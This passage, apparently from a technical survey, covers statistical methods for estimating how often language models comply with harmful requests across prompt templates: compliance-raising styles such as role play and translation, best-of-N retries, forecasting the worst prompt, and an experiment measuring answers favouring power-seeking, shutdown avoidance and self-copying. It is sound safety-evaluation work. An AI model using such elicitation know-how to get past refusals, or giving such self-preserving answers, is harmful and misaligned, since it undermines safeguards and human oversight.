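SORRY-Bench has the best structure for this question, with ten requests in each of 44 categories and every request rewritten in every style. But Xie and colleagues report each style's effect only as an average over all requests. Technical terms raised compliance by 8 to 19 points on all eight models. Phrasing requests as questions lowered it by 1 to 13 points on six of them. The effect of role play ranged from −4 points on Llama-3-8B to +30 on Mistral-7B, and the effect of translation into Tamil ranged from −49 to +56.

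Such averages can only bound the union rate, which is at least the best style's rate and at most the sum of all the rates. GPT-4o complied with 95% of the requests under its most effective style, so its union rate over the 20 styles is between 95% and 100%. For a model with many styles at 20%, the bounds would be too wide to be useful. The outcomes for each request under each style would give the exact rate and show whether, for example, technical terms increase compliance mainly on requests for dangerous knowledge.

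### What the remedies cost

The most direct remedy is to give every template a separate parameter for each category of request, which replaces $\theta_i - \beta_j$ with

$$\theta_{i,c(j)} - \beta_j,$$

where $c(j)$ is the category of request $j$. This amounts to fitting a Rasch model to each category separately. With two categories, it fits the example of templates A and B perfectly. Its price is that the categories no longer share data about a template. With 800 cells, 100 templates and four categories, each template has only two outcomes per category. Keeping eight would take 3,200 cells, a third of a 100 by 100 grid.

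Detecting these differences reliably takes even more data. Suppose a template raises the log-odds of compliance by 1 more on one category than on another. To estimate that difference with a standard error of 0.5, even if all request difficulties were known, an evaluator would need about 32 cells per category for each template when compliance is near 50%, and about 89 when it is near 10%. With 100 templates and two categories, the totals are 6,400 and 17,800 cells, and the second is more than the 10,000 cells in a 100 by 100 grid.

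An evaluator can use fewer cells by estimating fewer quantities. One option is to shrink the category effects toward zero, as Zhang, Patel and colleagues do with $\tau$. The data are then needed mainly to estimate the typical size of these effects, which would be enough to tell whether a predicted union rate can be trusted at all. Another option is to use PromptEval's template features. With 25 features and four categories, giving each category its own feature weights means estimating 100 weights instead of 25, which leaves eight cells per weight at a budget of 800. However, templates with similar text would still get similar effects.

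Both methods need categories in advance, and the obvious ones may not be the right ones. Xie and colleagues correlated the compliance rates of 56 language models between categories. Requests for medical and legal advice had correlations below 0.5 with every other category, while the widely discussed types of harm were more closely related. If templates behave like models in this respect, which nobody has checked, a split between professional advice and everything else would capture more than a finer division of crimes.

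Multidimensional item response theory estimates from the data which requests respond to which templates, so it needs no categories. If all discriminations are positive, as the prior of Fonseca Rivera and colleagues requires, the ordinary 2PL model can't represent a change of template that makes one request easier and another harder. The crossing in the example is possible with two or more dimensions, or with discriminations of either sign. But the model must then estimate these sensitivities separately for every request, which takes many more than eight outcomes per request. As the earlier parameter counts showed, 800 cells of a 100 by 100 grid are too few to fit such a model.

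An evaluator who wants only the union rate can skip the statistical model and run every template on a random sample of requests. The share of sampled requests with at least one success is an unbiased estimate of the union rate, however templates and requests interact. But with 100 templates, 800 cells cover only eight requests, which gives a standard error of 18 percentage points if the true union rate is 50%. Sampling 50 requests lowers the standard error to 7 points but requires 5,000 cells.

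## What if the behavior is rare, or only the worst template matters?

Running every template on a random sample of requests gives a useful union rate only if the behavior turns up in the sample. If one request in a thousand triggers the behavior under any template, a sample of 50 requests misses it 95% of the time. Methods that fill in missing cells have the same problem. The problem is just as severe when refusal rates are near 100%, because compliance is then the rare outcome. On some safety benchmarks, most models already score above 95%.

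### Information at extreme rates

Because a cell with probability $p$ of giving a 1 provides only $p(1-p)$ units of information, a standard error of 0.5 log-odds takes $4/(p(1-p))$ cells:

| True rate | Information per cell | Cells needed | Expected events in those cells |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 16 | 8 |
| 5% | 0.0475 | 84 | 4.2 |
| 1% | 0.0099 | 404 | 4.0 |
| 0.1% | 0.0010 | 4,004 | 4.0 |

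For a rare behavior, an error of 0.5 log-odds means the estimated rate could be off by a factor of about 1.6 in either direction. Even that rough precision requires observing the behavior about four times, no matter how many cells without it are sampled.

Tighter estimates need far more runs. In *Measuring Five-Nines Reliability*, Kim, Gu and colleagues (2026) calculate that estimating a failure rate of 1 in 100,000 to within a tenth of its value takes 10 million runs, enough to see about 100 failures.

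### Ten bad templates among a hundred

In a hypothetical grid of 100 templates by 200 requests, a cell is 1 if the model misbehaves. An evaluator runs 1,000 cells, or 5% of the grid, with ten per template. Ninety templates never trigger the behavior, and each of the other ten triggers it on 5% of requests.

The ten bad templates get 10 cells each, so the evaluator should expect about five events in total. Each bad template has only a 40% chance of showing at least one, since $1-0.95^{10} \approx 0.40$, so about six of the ten will show none, just like the 90 safe templates. Ten clean answers are weak evidence that a template is safe. A template that misbehaves on 26% of requests still produces ten clean answers 5% of the time, so the one-sided 95% upper bound for a template with 0 events in 10 is about 26%.

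The next table compares this pool with two others. In the safe pool no template ever triggers the behavior, and in the even pool every template has a 0.5% chance of triggering it on each run.

| Pool | Mean rate | Worst template | Chance of no event in 1,000 cells | Chance that some template shows two or more events |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Safe | 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% |
| Even | 0.5% | 0.5% | under 1% | 10% |
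| Ten bad templates | 0.5% | 5% | under 1% | nearly 60% |

The pool with bad templates is easy to distinguish from the safe pool, because a single event rules out the safe pool. Distinguishing the pool with bad templates from the even pool is much harder, because the only clue is whether several events fall on the same template.

Plain averages overstate the worst template's rate. In this pool the highest average is at least 10%, twice the true worst rate, whenever any event appears, and in nearly 60% of draws it is 20% or more. The template with the highest average is certain to be a bad one, but only because the other 90 never produce the behavior. If those 90 had a rate of 0.5%, about four of them would show a single event, compared with about three of the bad ones.

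W1 error can be low even when an estimate misses these failures. An evaluator who reports 0% for all 100 templates misses every bad one, but has a W1 error of 0.5 points, smaller than any mean error that Tironi and colleagues measured on accuracy benchmarks.

In *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, Parulekar and Liu (2026) study how to estimate probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000, and how to score those estimates. Squared error barely penalizes a wrong estimate at such rates, and losses based on ratios or logarithms are undefined when the estimate is exactly zero. Their loss stays finite at zero and has a setting for how much more to penalize underestimates than overestimates. This setting can change which method scores best. In tests on small transformers, their own estimator did best on two of three models when the penalties were roughly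 symmetric, but another estimator that tended to overestimate could do better when underestimates were penalized much more.

### What pooling, template features and more cells would change

Fitting a Beta distribution pools the templates' counts. In a typical draw from the pool with ten bad templates, three templates show one event, one shows two, and 96 show none. The fitted distribution has a mean of 0.5% and a standard deviation of 1.4 points, close to the true 1.5, but its 95th percentile is about 3%, below the true 5%. The fit also gives more sensible rates than the plain averages for templates with events, estimating 3.3% instead of 10% for one event and 6.2% instead of 20% for two. The 96 templates with no events all get about 0.35%, although six of them have a true rate of 5%.

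These results depend on the one template with two events. In about 40% of draws, no template has more than one event. The fitted spread between templates is then zero, and every template gets the same estimated rate.

The logistic fits do worse. As in the earlier refusal example, a template's Rasch parameter diverges when all its outcomes are the same, which happens here for about 96 of the 100 templates. Using template features instead leaves a similar problem with the requests. Each request gets five cells, and about 195 of the 200 requests show no event. Like requests with only one cell, these provide no information about which templates are worse. The remaining five or so requests supply about 25 cells for estimating 25 feature weights and five difficulties. Thirty parameters can generally fit 25 cells exactly, so the weights diverge as well.

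When the behavior is rare, the penalty or prior determines the estimated rate for each template. A strong penalty puts every estimate near the overall rate of 0.5%, and a weak one gives extreme estimates to whichever templates happened to show an event.

Even a small correction for zero counts acts as a prior. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues estimated how often OpenAI's models would misbehave per 100,000 conversation turns. To compare rates by their ratios without dividing by zero, they replaced $K$ events in $N$ turns with $(K+\tfrac12)/(N+1)$. The correction hardly matters when $N$ is large, and they analyzed about 1.3 million conversations. For a template with ten cells, however, it turns zero events into a rate of 4.5%. Applying it to every template in the example would give an average estimate of 5%, ten times the true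 value.

Template features help if the bad templates have one in common. If all ten bad templates use a role-play framing and no safe template does, the evaluator can compare 100 role-play cells containing five events with 900 other cells containing none. The estimated rate for role play is 5%, with a 95% interval of 1.6% to 11.3%, and the upper bound on the rate for the other templates is 0.33%.

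Failures sometimes cluster in this way. Kim and colleagues tested math word problems with blanks for names and numbers, and a single value in one blank often accounted for most of a model's errors. In a juggling problem, 82% of the failures by the small open model gpt-oss-20b occurred when the fraction of blue balls was 2/7.

But the evaluator has to choose the feature before looking at the outcomes. If 25 yes-or-no features each split the pool in half at random, there is a 96% chance that the four templates with events all match on at least one feature.

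The most reliable remedy is to sample more cells. With 51 distinct requests per template, each bad template has a 95% chance of showing the behavior at least once. Across the whole pool, that takes 5,100 cells, about a quarter of the grid. An evaluator can use fewer cells by choosing later ones based on earlier outcomes, but then has to correct the estimates for that choice.

### The worst template in the pool, and the worst anyone could write

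An estimate of the worst template is less reliable than the estimates for individual templates, because taking the maximum tends to select a template with a large error. Even on accuracy benchmarks, Maia Polo and colleagues needed more cells to estimate the 5th and 95th percentiles than the median, and the worst of 100 templates is more extreme than either percentile.

One way to express the uncertainty is to compute a posterior distribution for the extreme itself. Kher, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Sequential Bayesian Evaluation of Large Language Model Behavior*, do this for benchmark prompts that they run repeatedly. Each prompt has its own probability $\theta_m$ of producing the desired behavior and its own Beta prior. After $r_m$ successes in $n_m$ runs, the posterior is

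$$\theta_m \sim \mathrm{Beta}(\alpha_m + r_m,\; \beta_m + n_m - r_m).$$

A program draws a value of $\theta_m$ for every prompt, records the smallest, and repeats the process many times to get the distribution of the worst case. The same calculation works for templates if each template gets a random sample of requests.

With few cells per template, the estimate for the worst template depends largely on the prior. Suppose all 1,000 cells in a pool of 100 templates are clean. The posterior median for the worst template's misbehavior rate is 36% with an independent uniform prior for each template, and 30% with the prior that corresponds to the half-event correction. A Beta distribution fitted to the whole pool would put every template at 0%. The 1,000 clean cells show that the average rate is probably below 0.3%, but a single template at 26% would raise the average by only 0.26 points. The evaluator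 therefore has to assume something about how similar the templates are, or run more cells on each one.

The worst template that someone could write may not be in the grid, which has a fixed set of rows, so no completion method estimates how the model behaves on it. PromptEval can predict the model's behavior on a new template from the template's features, but only if it resembles the templates in the pool, and an attacker looks for ones that don't. Evaluators can search for such templates by red teaming, which means trying to make the model fail. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (Eshra, Al-Lawati and colleagues, 2026) points out that red teaming finds severe failures without showing how probable they are, because it deliberately changes which prompts the model receives. Failing to find a bad template also doesn't prove that none exists.

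If the pool of templates is a random sample from some source, such as a language model that writes system prompts, the evaluator can try to forecast how bad the worst template would be in a much larger sample from the same source.

### Forecasting the worst of many prompts

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, make such a forecast from prompts that have not yet caused a failure. They start from the elicitation probability, the chance that one sampled reply to a given prompt shows the behavior. Two prompts may both have produced only refusals, although one has a one-in-a-million chance of getting a harmful reply and the other a 1% chance. The forecast has four steps:

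1. Estimate the elicitation probability $p$ of every prompt in an evaluation set.
2. Convert each one to a score, $\psi = -\log(-\log p)$, which rises with $p$ and spreads out the very small probabilities.
3. Take the ten highest scores and fit a straight line to $\log S(\psi) = a\psi + b$, where $S(\psi)$ is the share of prompts with a score above $\psi$.
4. Extend the line. The score that one prompt in $n$ exceeds is $-(\log n + b)/a$.

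Suppose the fitted line rises by 0.5 for every tenfold increase in the number of prompts. Starting from 1,000 evaluated prompts, the forecast could look like this:

| Share of prompts that exceed it | Score | Elicitation probability | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 100 | −2.0 | 0.06% | observed |
| 1 in 1,000 | −1.5 | 1.1% | observed |
| 1 in 10,000 | −1.0 | 6.6% | forecast |
| 1 in 100,000 | −0.5 | 19% | forecast |

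The straight line comes from extreme value theory. Under fairly general conditions, the largest of many random draws follows one of three distributions, and for one of them, the Gumbel, $\log S$ is nearly linear in the tail. Jones and colleagues assume the scores belong to the Gumbel case. They argue for this by analogy with scaling laws, which describe how a language model's loss on held-out text falls regularly as developers train it with more computing power or data.

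The forecast answers a different question from a template distribution. $F$ and $Q$ describe the templates in the pool, and each $S_i$ is an average over requests. The forecast describes prompts that nobody has run, and it can refer to single prompts rather than averages. It also gives the aggregate risk, the chance of at least one bad reply when each of $n$ prompts gets one reply,

$$1-\prod_{i=1}^{n}(1-p_i),$$

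which can be high even if every $p_i$ is low. The forecast does not identify which prompt will be the worst.

An ordinary template grid is not enough for this forecast. One run per cell gives a 0 or a 1, not a probability, and a template with no events has a score of minus infinity. In the example with ten bad templates, only about four of the 100 templates would have a usable score, but the fit needs ten.

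### How accurate were the forecasts?

Jones and colleagues generated 100,000 queries for each of 19 dangerous chemicals and biological agents. They evaluated between 100 and 1,000 of these queries and forecast the highest elicitation probability among 10,000 to 90,000 others. To limit computation, they calculated the probability of one fixed harmful sentence, which takes a single pass through the model.

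Forecasts from a line fitted to the top ten scores were within a factor of ten of the truth 72% of the time. They were off by a factor of about 50 on average, so some misses were very large. The baseline, a normal distribution fitted to all the scores, was off by a factor of about 250 on average. The baseline's forecasts were too low in 72% of cases, compared with 34% for the line.

Checking for a fixed sentence misses other harmful replies, so Jones and colleagues also ran a smaller test on Claude 3.5 Haiku with 100 to 500 sampled replies per query. In 75% of cases, the forecast correctly predicted whether the highest elicitation probability would exceed 50%. Sampling 10,000 queries this way took at least a million replies.

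Another of their experiments is close to the template problem, with system prompts acting as templates. They wrote 100,000 system prompts that gave Claude 3.5 Sonnet various jobs and personalities, then asked multiple-choice questions about seeking power, avoiding shutdown and copying itself elsewhere. On single questions, the forecast of the worst system prompt's probability of a misaligned answer was off by 5 points on average, compared with 12 for the baseline. When they combined the answers to ten questions, which is closer to a template score, the two methods had similar errors. The tail fit may therefore help less when the target is the worst template's average over many requests.

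### When the line bends

Jones and colleagues assume that the evaluation prompts and the later ones come from the same distribution. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, show that the forecast can fail even when this is true. They split its error into three parts:

- **Noise in the highest scores** has the same distribution for every model, up to scale. With the usual way of assigning ranks to the top ten scores, it tends to make the forecast too high, which agrees with the overestimates that Jones and colleagues found.
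- **Curvature** appears when the true tail is not a straight line. It can push the forecast in either direction.
- **A rare kind of prompt** that is missing from the evaluation set makes the forecast too low, because the line describes only the common kinds.

The most worrying case for templates is a kind of failure that only a few of them have. If one template in 500 has such a failure, a random pool of 100 templates has an 82% chance of including none of them. A product with 10,000 customer-written system prompts would have about 20, and extrapolating from a pool that missed them would not reveal them.

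Schwarzer and Niekum also tested the forecast on real user prompts marked as toxic, scoring each by the probability that the reply would begin with an offensive word. The forecast was too low for all 11 models, from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. Schwarzer and Niekum propose fine-tuning the model to make its tail easier to forecast. This cut the squared error by factors of 14 and about 60 in their two main experiments, but outside auditors who cannot train the model cannot use this method.

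It is also hard to check from the data whether the tail has the right shape. *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile* (Zhou, 2026) measures shape by a number $\xi$ that is 0 for an exponential tail, positive for a heavier one and negative for one with an upper limit. The standard error of the estimated $\xi$ is about $(1+\xi)/\sqrt{n}$, where $n$ is the number of observations in the tail. With ten observations, this is about 0.3, too large to separate these cases reliably.

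In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, Zhou found a difference of 0.28 in $\xi$ between two versions of the same model, but with 30,000 prompts the difference was only 0.009. The pilot fit had passed a goodness-of-fit test, so passing one does not show that an estimate is reliable. The toxicity scores produced a false heavy tail because they cannot exceed 1. After Zhou converted them to log-odds, the tails of all four models were close to exponential or slightly lighter, which gives some support to the straight-line assumption for this one behavior.

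### Measuring probabilities too small to see

The forecast needs elicitation probabilities, and estimating them by plain sampling takes many samples. *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions* (Angell, Singhal and colleagues, 2026) uses importance sampling to reduce that number. It samples from a deliberately unsafe version of the model, made by adding a vector to the model's internal activations that makes refusal less likely. Each reply is weighted by its probability under the original model divided by its probability under the unsafe one. The weighted share of harmful replies is an unbiased estimate of the original model's rate. This method matched the estimates from 10,000 plain samples with 10 to 20 times fewer samples. It requires access to the model's weights, so only the model's developers, or users of open models, can apply it.

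Their results show that a single 0 in a grid can miss a behavior that appears when the model is sampled many times. Llama-3.1-8B gave a harmful reply to 1.6% of 313 harmful requests when it always chose its most likely next word. With 10,000 random replies per request, it gave at least one harmful reply to 74% of the requests.

Ordinary rewording also mattered. Angell and colleagues had another model paraphrase each request 25 times without trying to break the safety training. For one request about spreading xenophobia, the estimated chance of a harmful reply from Llama-3.1-8B was about one in 8 million with the original wording and 28% with the worst paraphrase. 10,000 samples are far too few to confirm the first figure, but the gap would be large even if that figure were inexact.

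They then used 30% of the paraphrases to predict the worst case among the other 70%, and the predictions were close. This is an easier test than the forecasts of Jones and colleagues, since the second set was only 2.3 times as large as the first. The random split also could put paraphrases of the same request in both sets.

Eshra and colleagues estimate rare probabilities without access to the weights. Their program starts with random prompts and keeps those with the most severe replies, for example the top tenth. It makes small changes to these prompts, keeps only variants whose replies are still at least that severe, and repeats with a higher threshold. If three rounds each keep a tenth and half of the final prompts reach the target, the estimated probability is $0.1^3 \times 0.5 = 0.05\%$.

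The method works through intermediate levels of severity, so a refusal label of 0 or 1 is not enough. Eshra and colleagues tested it on overlong and repetitive replies, using prompts made of random tokens. They warn that the probabilities are for comparing models under fixed conditions and do not predict how often real users will see the behavior.

Someone who retries the same request many times presents another kind of extreme. *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (2026) gives each request its own success probability, drawn from a Beta distribution with parameters $\alpha$ and $\beta$. For large $N$, the share of requests on which at least one of $N$ attempts succeeds is approximately

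$$1-\frac{\Gamma(\alpha+\beta)}{\Gamma(\beta)}\,N^{-\alpha},$$

where $\Gamma$ is the gamma function. With $\alpha = 0.3$ and $\beta = 3$, for example, one attempt succeeds on 9% of requests, ten attempts on 37%, 100 on 67% and 1,000 on 83%. The exponent $\alpha$ depends on how many requests have a success probability near zero. In this setting the long-run risk is therefore determined by the most resistant requests, not by the most vulnerable ones that the extreme-value forecast is designed to find.

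## Which cells should be run, and how can the estimate be checked?

An evaluator who can run a fixed number of cells can spread them over many templates and requests or concentrate them on a few. The better choice depends on which of the five targets matters. The options can be compared on an invented grid of 60 templates and 200 requests, which has 12,000 cells. An outcome of 1 is a refusal, the mean refusal rate is 85%, and the evaluator can run 1,200 cells for the main estimate.

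The variance of a single outcome in this grid is 0.85 × 0.15 = 0.1275. Suppose that differences between requests account for 0.060 of it and differences between templates account for 0.003 (a standard deviation of 5.5 points). The remaining 0.0645 comes from randomness between runs and from template effects that vary by request.

### Four designs that ignore the outcomes

| How the 1,200 runs are spent | Standard error of the overall mean | Standard error of the difference between two templates |
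|---|---|---|
| Cells at random | 1.0 points | 11 points |
| Balanced, with 20 cells per template and 6 per request | 0.7 points | 11 points |
| The same 20 requests for every template | 5.2 points | 8 points |
| 240 balanced cells, five runs each | 1.7 points | 25 points |

All these errors refer to plain averages, and the last row assumes that reruns of a cell always agree.

Balanced sampling gives the best estimate of the overall mean because every template and every request counts equally, so their differences cancel out. It also works well for estimating the template distribution. Each template gets its own draw of requests, so a Beta fit can subtract the noise, and each request appears under six templates, so an item response model can estimate its difficulty. If the difficulties were known, the error of a difference between two templates would fall from 11 points to about 8. Maia Polo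 and colleagues rejected choosing cells at random as unstable, and here it would typically give a template anywhere from 12 to 28 cells.

Running the same 20 requests under every template is the simplest way to compare two templates, because both are tested on equally difficult requests. But an unusually easy set of requests raises all 60 scores together, which is why the overall mean is so imprecise. This is also the only design in the table with complete columns, so it is the only one where the evaluator can count the union rate directly. With 20 requests and a union rate near 50%, the standard error of that count is 11 points.

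An evaluator could choose the most informative requests to share across templates instead of choosing them at random. Spagliardi and colleagues describe fixed subsets made up of the items with the highest total Fisher information across models they had already tested. On a template grid, these would mostly be borderline requests. Their plain average would understate an 85% refusal rate, so the evaluator would need a fitted model to convert it into a score for all 200 requests.

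For any target that averages over cells, runs are better used on new cells than on repeats. Repeats are useful for separating randomness from the effects of wording, and a few are enough. *Ask Which, Not How Good* (2026), which studies benchmarks scored by a language model, points out that a design with a single run per combination cannot measure its noise floor. A cell with refusal probability $p$ gives different outcomes in two runs with probability $2p(1-p)$, so half the share of disagreeing pairs estimates the variance due to randomness. If the evaluator reruns 100 cells and 8 disagree, that variance is about 0.04. Templates that act differently on different requests would then account for only about 0.025 of the 0.0645 variance left over in the invented grid.

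Repeats also help when the target involves squares of noisy averages, such as a variance between prompts. *Second-Order Response Laws for LLM Judges* (2026) reports that, for language models acting as judges, noise that enters the estimate linearly depends only on the total number of calls, while noise that enters as a square shrinks with more repeats. Error from differences between items shrinks only with more items.

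### Why adaptive samples need a model or weights

In adaptive sampling, the evaluator chooses the next cells based on the outcomes so far. This suits a search for the best or worst template, because there is little point in running more cells for templates that are clearly in the middle. However, it biases plain averages.

*Why Adaptively Collected Data Have Negative Bias* (Nie, Tian and colleagues, 2017) proves that every option's average is too low in expectation when the sampling rule favors options with higher averages so far. Its smallest example has two options, which here can be two templates that each trigger misbehavior on half of requests. The evaluator runs each template once, then spends a third run on the one with the higher average, or on the first template if they tie. The expected average for each template is 43.75% instead of 50%. A template whose first run shows no misbehavior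 often stays at 0% because the evaluator does not run it again, while a template whose first run shows misbehavior is more likely to get a second run, which lowers its average half the time.

The higher of the two averages is biased upward. Its expected value in this example is 69%, because taking the maximum favors results that are high by chance. An auditor who searches adaptively for the worst template can therefore understate the rates of templates in general while overstating the rate of the template reported as worst.

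Choosing requests adaptively causes a similar problem. *Active Testing* (2021) gives the example of testing a model on the points where it is least certain, which overestimates its error because those points tend to be harder than average. In a refusal grid, the least certain requests are refused about half the time, so a sample of only those requests would give an estimated refusal rate far below 85%.

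One remedy is to estimate from a fitted model instead of from averages, though the estimate's accuracy then depends on the model. The likelihood stays correct if the sampling rule uses only outcomes that also go into the fit. Kher and colleagues rely on this when they update a Beta posterior after every run.

The other remedy is weighting. In *Efficient Evaluation of LLM Performance with Statistical Guarantees*, Wu, Nair and Candès keep a prediction $\hat p_j$ for each question and draw the next question $j$ with a known probability $q(j)$. After observing the outcome $z_j$, they compute

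$$\phi = \frac{1}{J}\sum_{k=1}^{J}\hat p_k + \frac{1}{J}\cdot\frac{z_j-\hat p_j}{q(j)}.$$

The first term is the score that the predictions imply. The second corrects it by the error on the question just asked, with more weight if that question was unlikely to be drawn. The average of the $\phi$ values over all draws is unbiased no matter how bad the predictions are. The formula was designed for one model on one set of questions, but it also works when the $J$ questions are all 12,000 cells of a grid.

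Suppose a template faces ten requests, and the predicted chance of refusal is 95% for eight of them and 50% for the other two. The predictions imply a score of 86%. If the evaluator draws each borderline request with probability 0.3 and each of the others with probability 0.05, an outcome on a borderline request moves $\phi$ up or down by 0.17, while a compliance on one of the other eight lowers it by 1.9. These changes average out over many draws, but over a few dozen, one unexpected outcome can dominate the result. *Are We Testing Too Much?* (2026), a survey of ways to shorten benchmarks, warns of this instability and recommends recording every selection.

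Wu, Nair and Candès proved that, if the true probability $p$ of each outcome were known, the best sampling rate would be proportional to $\sqrt{p(1-p)}$. A request with a 50% chance of refusal would be sampled five times as often as one with a 99% chance. Their method also mixes in some uniform sampling so that no question's chance of being sampled gets too close to zero. It produced confidence intervals as narrow as those from uniform sampling with up to five times fewer queries, but it made its predictions from the results of earlier models, which aren't available for the first refusal grid on a new set of templates.

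Their intervals are also valid only in large samples. A standard inequality gives an interval that holds at any sample size, but with 1,200 queries its half-width would be 1.57, more than the whole range from 0 to 1. The method may draw the same question more than once, and they show that improvised versions that avoid repeats can lose their coverage. A follow-up, *Pro-Active Inference* (2026), solves this with a version that never repeats a question and is unbiased at any sample size.

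A simpler solution for the worst template is to search adaptively and then estimate the chosen template's rate only from cells not used in the search.

### Why allocation studies disagree

Researchers have recommended three different ways to divide a budget. In *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking*, Messing (2026) recommended adding items first and then prompts. Helm and Priebe recommended adding wordings. Kher and colleagues recommended rerunning the prompts whose status is least certain.

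Messing starts from the variance of an overall mean. Leaving out the terms for judges and temperature, a design that runs $I'$ templates on the same $J'$ items, $R$ times each, has

$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{V_{\text{item}}}{J'} + \frac{V_{\text{template}}}{I'} + \frac{V_{\text{interaction}}}{I'J'} + \frac{V_{\text{run}}}{I'J'R}.$$

Repeating a cell reduces only the last term, and running new cells reduces that term just as well. To estimate the variances, Messing recommends a small pilot that crosses all the factors.

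On MMLU, differences between questions made up about 80% of the variance of the estimated accuracy, and everything involving the prompt made up 2.7%. Messing then compared three plans that used the same number of calls. The first used one prompt and asked each question three times. The second used one prompt and as many different questions as possible. The third, based on the formula, also started with different questions but moved on to other prompts when the questions ran out. The first plan's error was 1.6 to 2.4 times the third's. The second plan's error stopped falling once it had used all 200 questions, and when many calls were allowed, the third plan's error was half as large.

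The "items first" advice holds only for prompts that work. Messing excluded a fifth prompt, which lacked the instruction to answer with a letter and so produced many cut-off replies. Scoring those replies as wrong would have raised the prompts' share of the variance from 2.7% to 70%.

Messing's safety example uses fixed replies from four models to AILuminate, a safety benchmark, and varies the wording of the judge's instructions. The wording contributed less than 0.5% of the variance and the choice of judge 43.8%. Using three judges and three wordings instead of one of each cut the standard error by 49% at nine times the cost. This implies that adding requests to a refusal evaluation does not remove a judge's bias, but the example does not measure how templates change a model's refusals.

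In *When prompt perturbations break your A/B test*, Helm and Priebe (2026) studied surveys in which language models play shoppers. Each shopper says whether it would buy sneakers or boots, and each message comes in several paraphrases. A paraphrase tends to shift many shoppers in the same direction, so asking more shoppers with the same few paraphrases repeats the same error. When Helm and Priebe compared two sets of sneaker paraphrases, which should show no preference, standard tests at the 5% level found a difference in more than 80% of trials in the worst settings.

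Their own test treats paraphrases as the units of evidence. With 50 shoppers and Mistral's 14-billion-parameter model, it detected the preference between sneakers and boots every time with 20 paraphrases and 5 repeats, but only 49% of the time with 5 paraphrases and 20 repeats. In simulations, a budget ratio of 1:10:1 for shoppers, paraphrases and repeats was best in nearly all settings.

Kher and colleagues use a fixed set of prompts and choose which one to run again. They estimate how many prompts the system succeeds on with a probability above a threshold. After each run, their greedy algorithm picks the prompt whose next outcome should most reduce the variance of that count. The algorithm needed 43% to 44% fewer generations than cycling through the prompts on two sets of agentic tasks, one of household tasks in a text simulation and one of questions that require web search.

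That saving is smaller when error is measured differently. Kher and colleagues first measured error against the estimate from all their stored generations. At ten generations per prompt, cycling had more than three times the error of the greedy algorithm on the agentic tasks. When they measured error against the plain count of prompts whose observed success rate exceeded the threshold, cycling's error was only 2% and 11% larger. They note that this count is noisy because they had only 20 generations per prompt.

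On JailbreakBench, a set of 100 harmful requests, the greedy algorithm saved no runs at a threshold of 95%. GPT-4o-mini refused nearly all the requests nearly always, and under the prior used, it takes almost 40 refusals in a row to be 95% sure that a request's refusal rate is above 95%. Almost every request therefore needed many runs, which left little to gain from choosing among them. At a threshold of 80%, nine refusals in a row are enough, so the algorithm could concentrate on the few uncertain requests. It saved 54% to 84% of runs at thresholds of 80% or lower.

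The recommendations differ because the papers estimate different things. Messing estimates a level of accuracy, which depends most on how difficult the questions are. Helm and Priebe estimate a difference between two messages. Since each shopper judges both messages, differences between shoppers largely cancel, leaving differences between wordings. Kher and colleagues estimate the success probability of each prompt, which requires rerunning that prompt.

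The formula makes the first two cases comparable. For a fixed number of cells and one run each, the first two terms are smallest when the ratio of items to templates equals the ratio of their variances:

$$\frac{J'}{I'} = \frac{V_{\text{item}}}{V_{\text{template}}}.$$

In the invented refusal grid the ratio is 20, so the best complete block would have about 8 templates and 150 requests. If the differences between requests canceled, as they do for shoppers, the best block would have far more templates. But an evaluator with a whole grid does not need a complete block. For a refusal rate meant to hold for new templates and requests, the standard error is 2.9 points with the 8 by 150 block and 2.0 points with 1,200 balanced cells spread over all 60 templates and 200 requests.

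### Checking the fit on the invented grid

The evaluator therefore runs 1,200 balanced cells. The 200 requests fall into four categories of 50 (weapons, fraud, drugs and medical advice), and the 60 templates fall into four families of 15, one of which is role play. All the results below are invented, with sizes consistent with the variances assumed earlier.

To check the estimate, the evaluator also runs every combination of 10 random templates and 40 random requests, ten from each category. About 40 of these 400 cells are already in the balanced sample, so this block adds about 360 calls. The evaluator uses the extra cells only for the checks, because including them in the plain averages would give those templates and requests too much weight. Rerunning 100 cells to measure randomness brings the total to about 1,660 calls.

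The first check is prediction. The evaluator splits the 1,200 cells into five parts, fits the model on four of them, predicts the fifth, and rotates until every cell has served as a test. The error is the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome:

| Prediction for a held-out cell | Error |
|---|---|
| The overall mean, for every cell | 0.1275 |
| Request difficulty only | 0.0789 |
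| Request difficulty plus a template effect (the additive model) | 0.0776 |

The additive model easily beats the constant, but nearly all of that gain comes from knowing which requests are hard, so it would be almost as large if the templates made no difference. The gap between the last two rows tests whether the template effects are real. It is 0.0013, with a standard error of about 0.0005. A more complex model, such as matrix completion with several patterns, has to beat 0.0776 to justify its extra parameters.

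The evaluator can use the block to test the estimate by drawing 20 cells per template, or about 5 per request, close to the main sample's 20 and 6. The program fits the model to these 200 cells and predicts each template's average on the 20 outcomes left out, then repeats this with 200 different draws. The typical error is 7.3 points for the additive model and 8.2 for request difficulty alone. Even an additive model with the true parameters would have an error of 5.7 points, because an average of 20 outcomes also depends on chance and on template effects specific to single requests.

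With only ten templates, the gap between 7.3 and 8.2 could be chance. The rehearsal is better at exposing large failures, such as the extreme predictions of an item response fit without a penalty. The repeated draws also show how much the result depends on which cells were run. *Are We Testing Too Much?* recommends the same exercise for adaptive methods, including repeating the whole selection process. If repeated runs give different scores, it suggests recalibrating, sampling more uniformly or running the full benchmark.

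The block also gives a union rate without a statistical model. At least one of the ten templates got compliance on 19 of the block's 40 requests. The additive model predicts 15, and chance moves the count by about 3, so the two are consistent. The union rate for all 60 templates can't be lower than for these ten.

The third check tests whether a template's effect depends on the kind of request. The evaluator sorts the held-out predictions by template family and request category into 16 groups of about 75 cells. For role play on medical advice, the additive model predicts 45 refusals and the grid has 34. The standard deviation of the count is about 3.4, and a gap this large would appear by chance in at least one of the 16 groups only about 2% of the time. Because the fit roughly matches each template's total refusals, it predicts too few for role play in the other categories. The evaluator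 should therefore report role play on medical advice separately.

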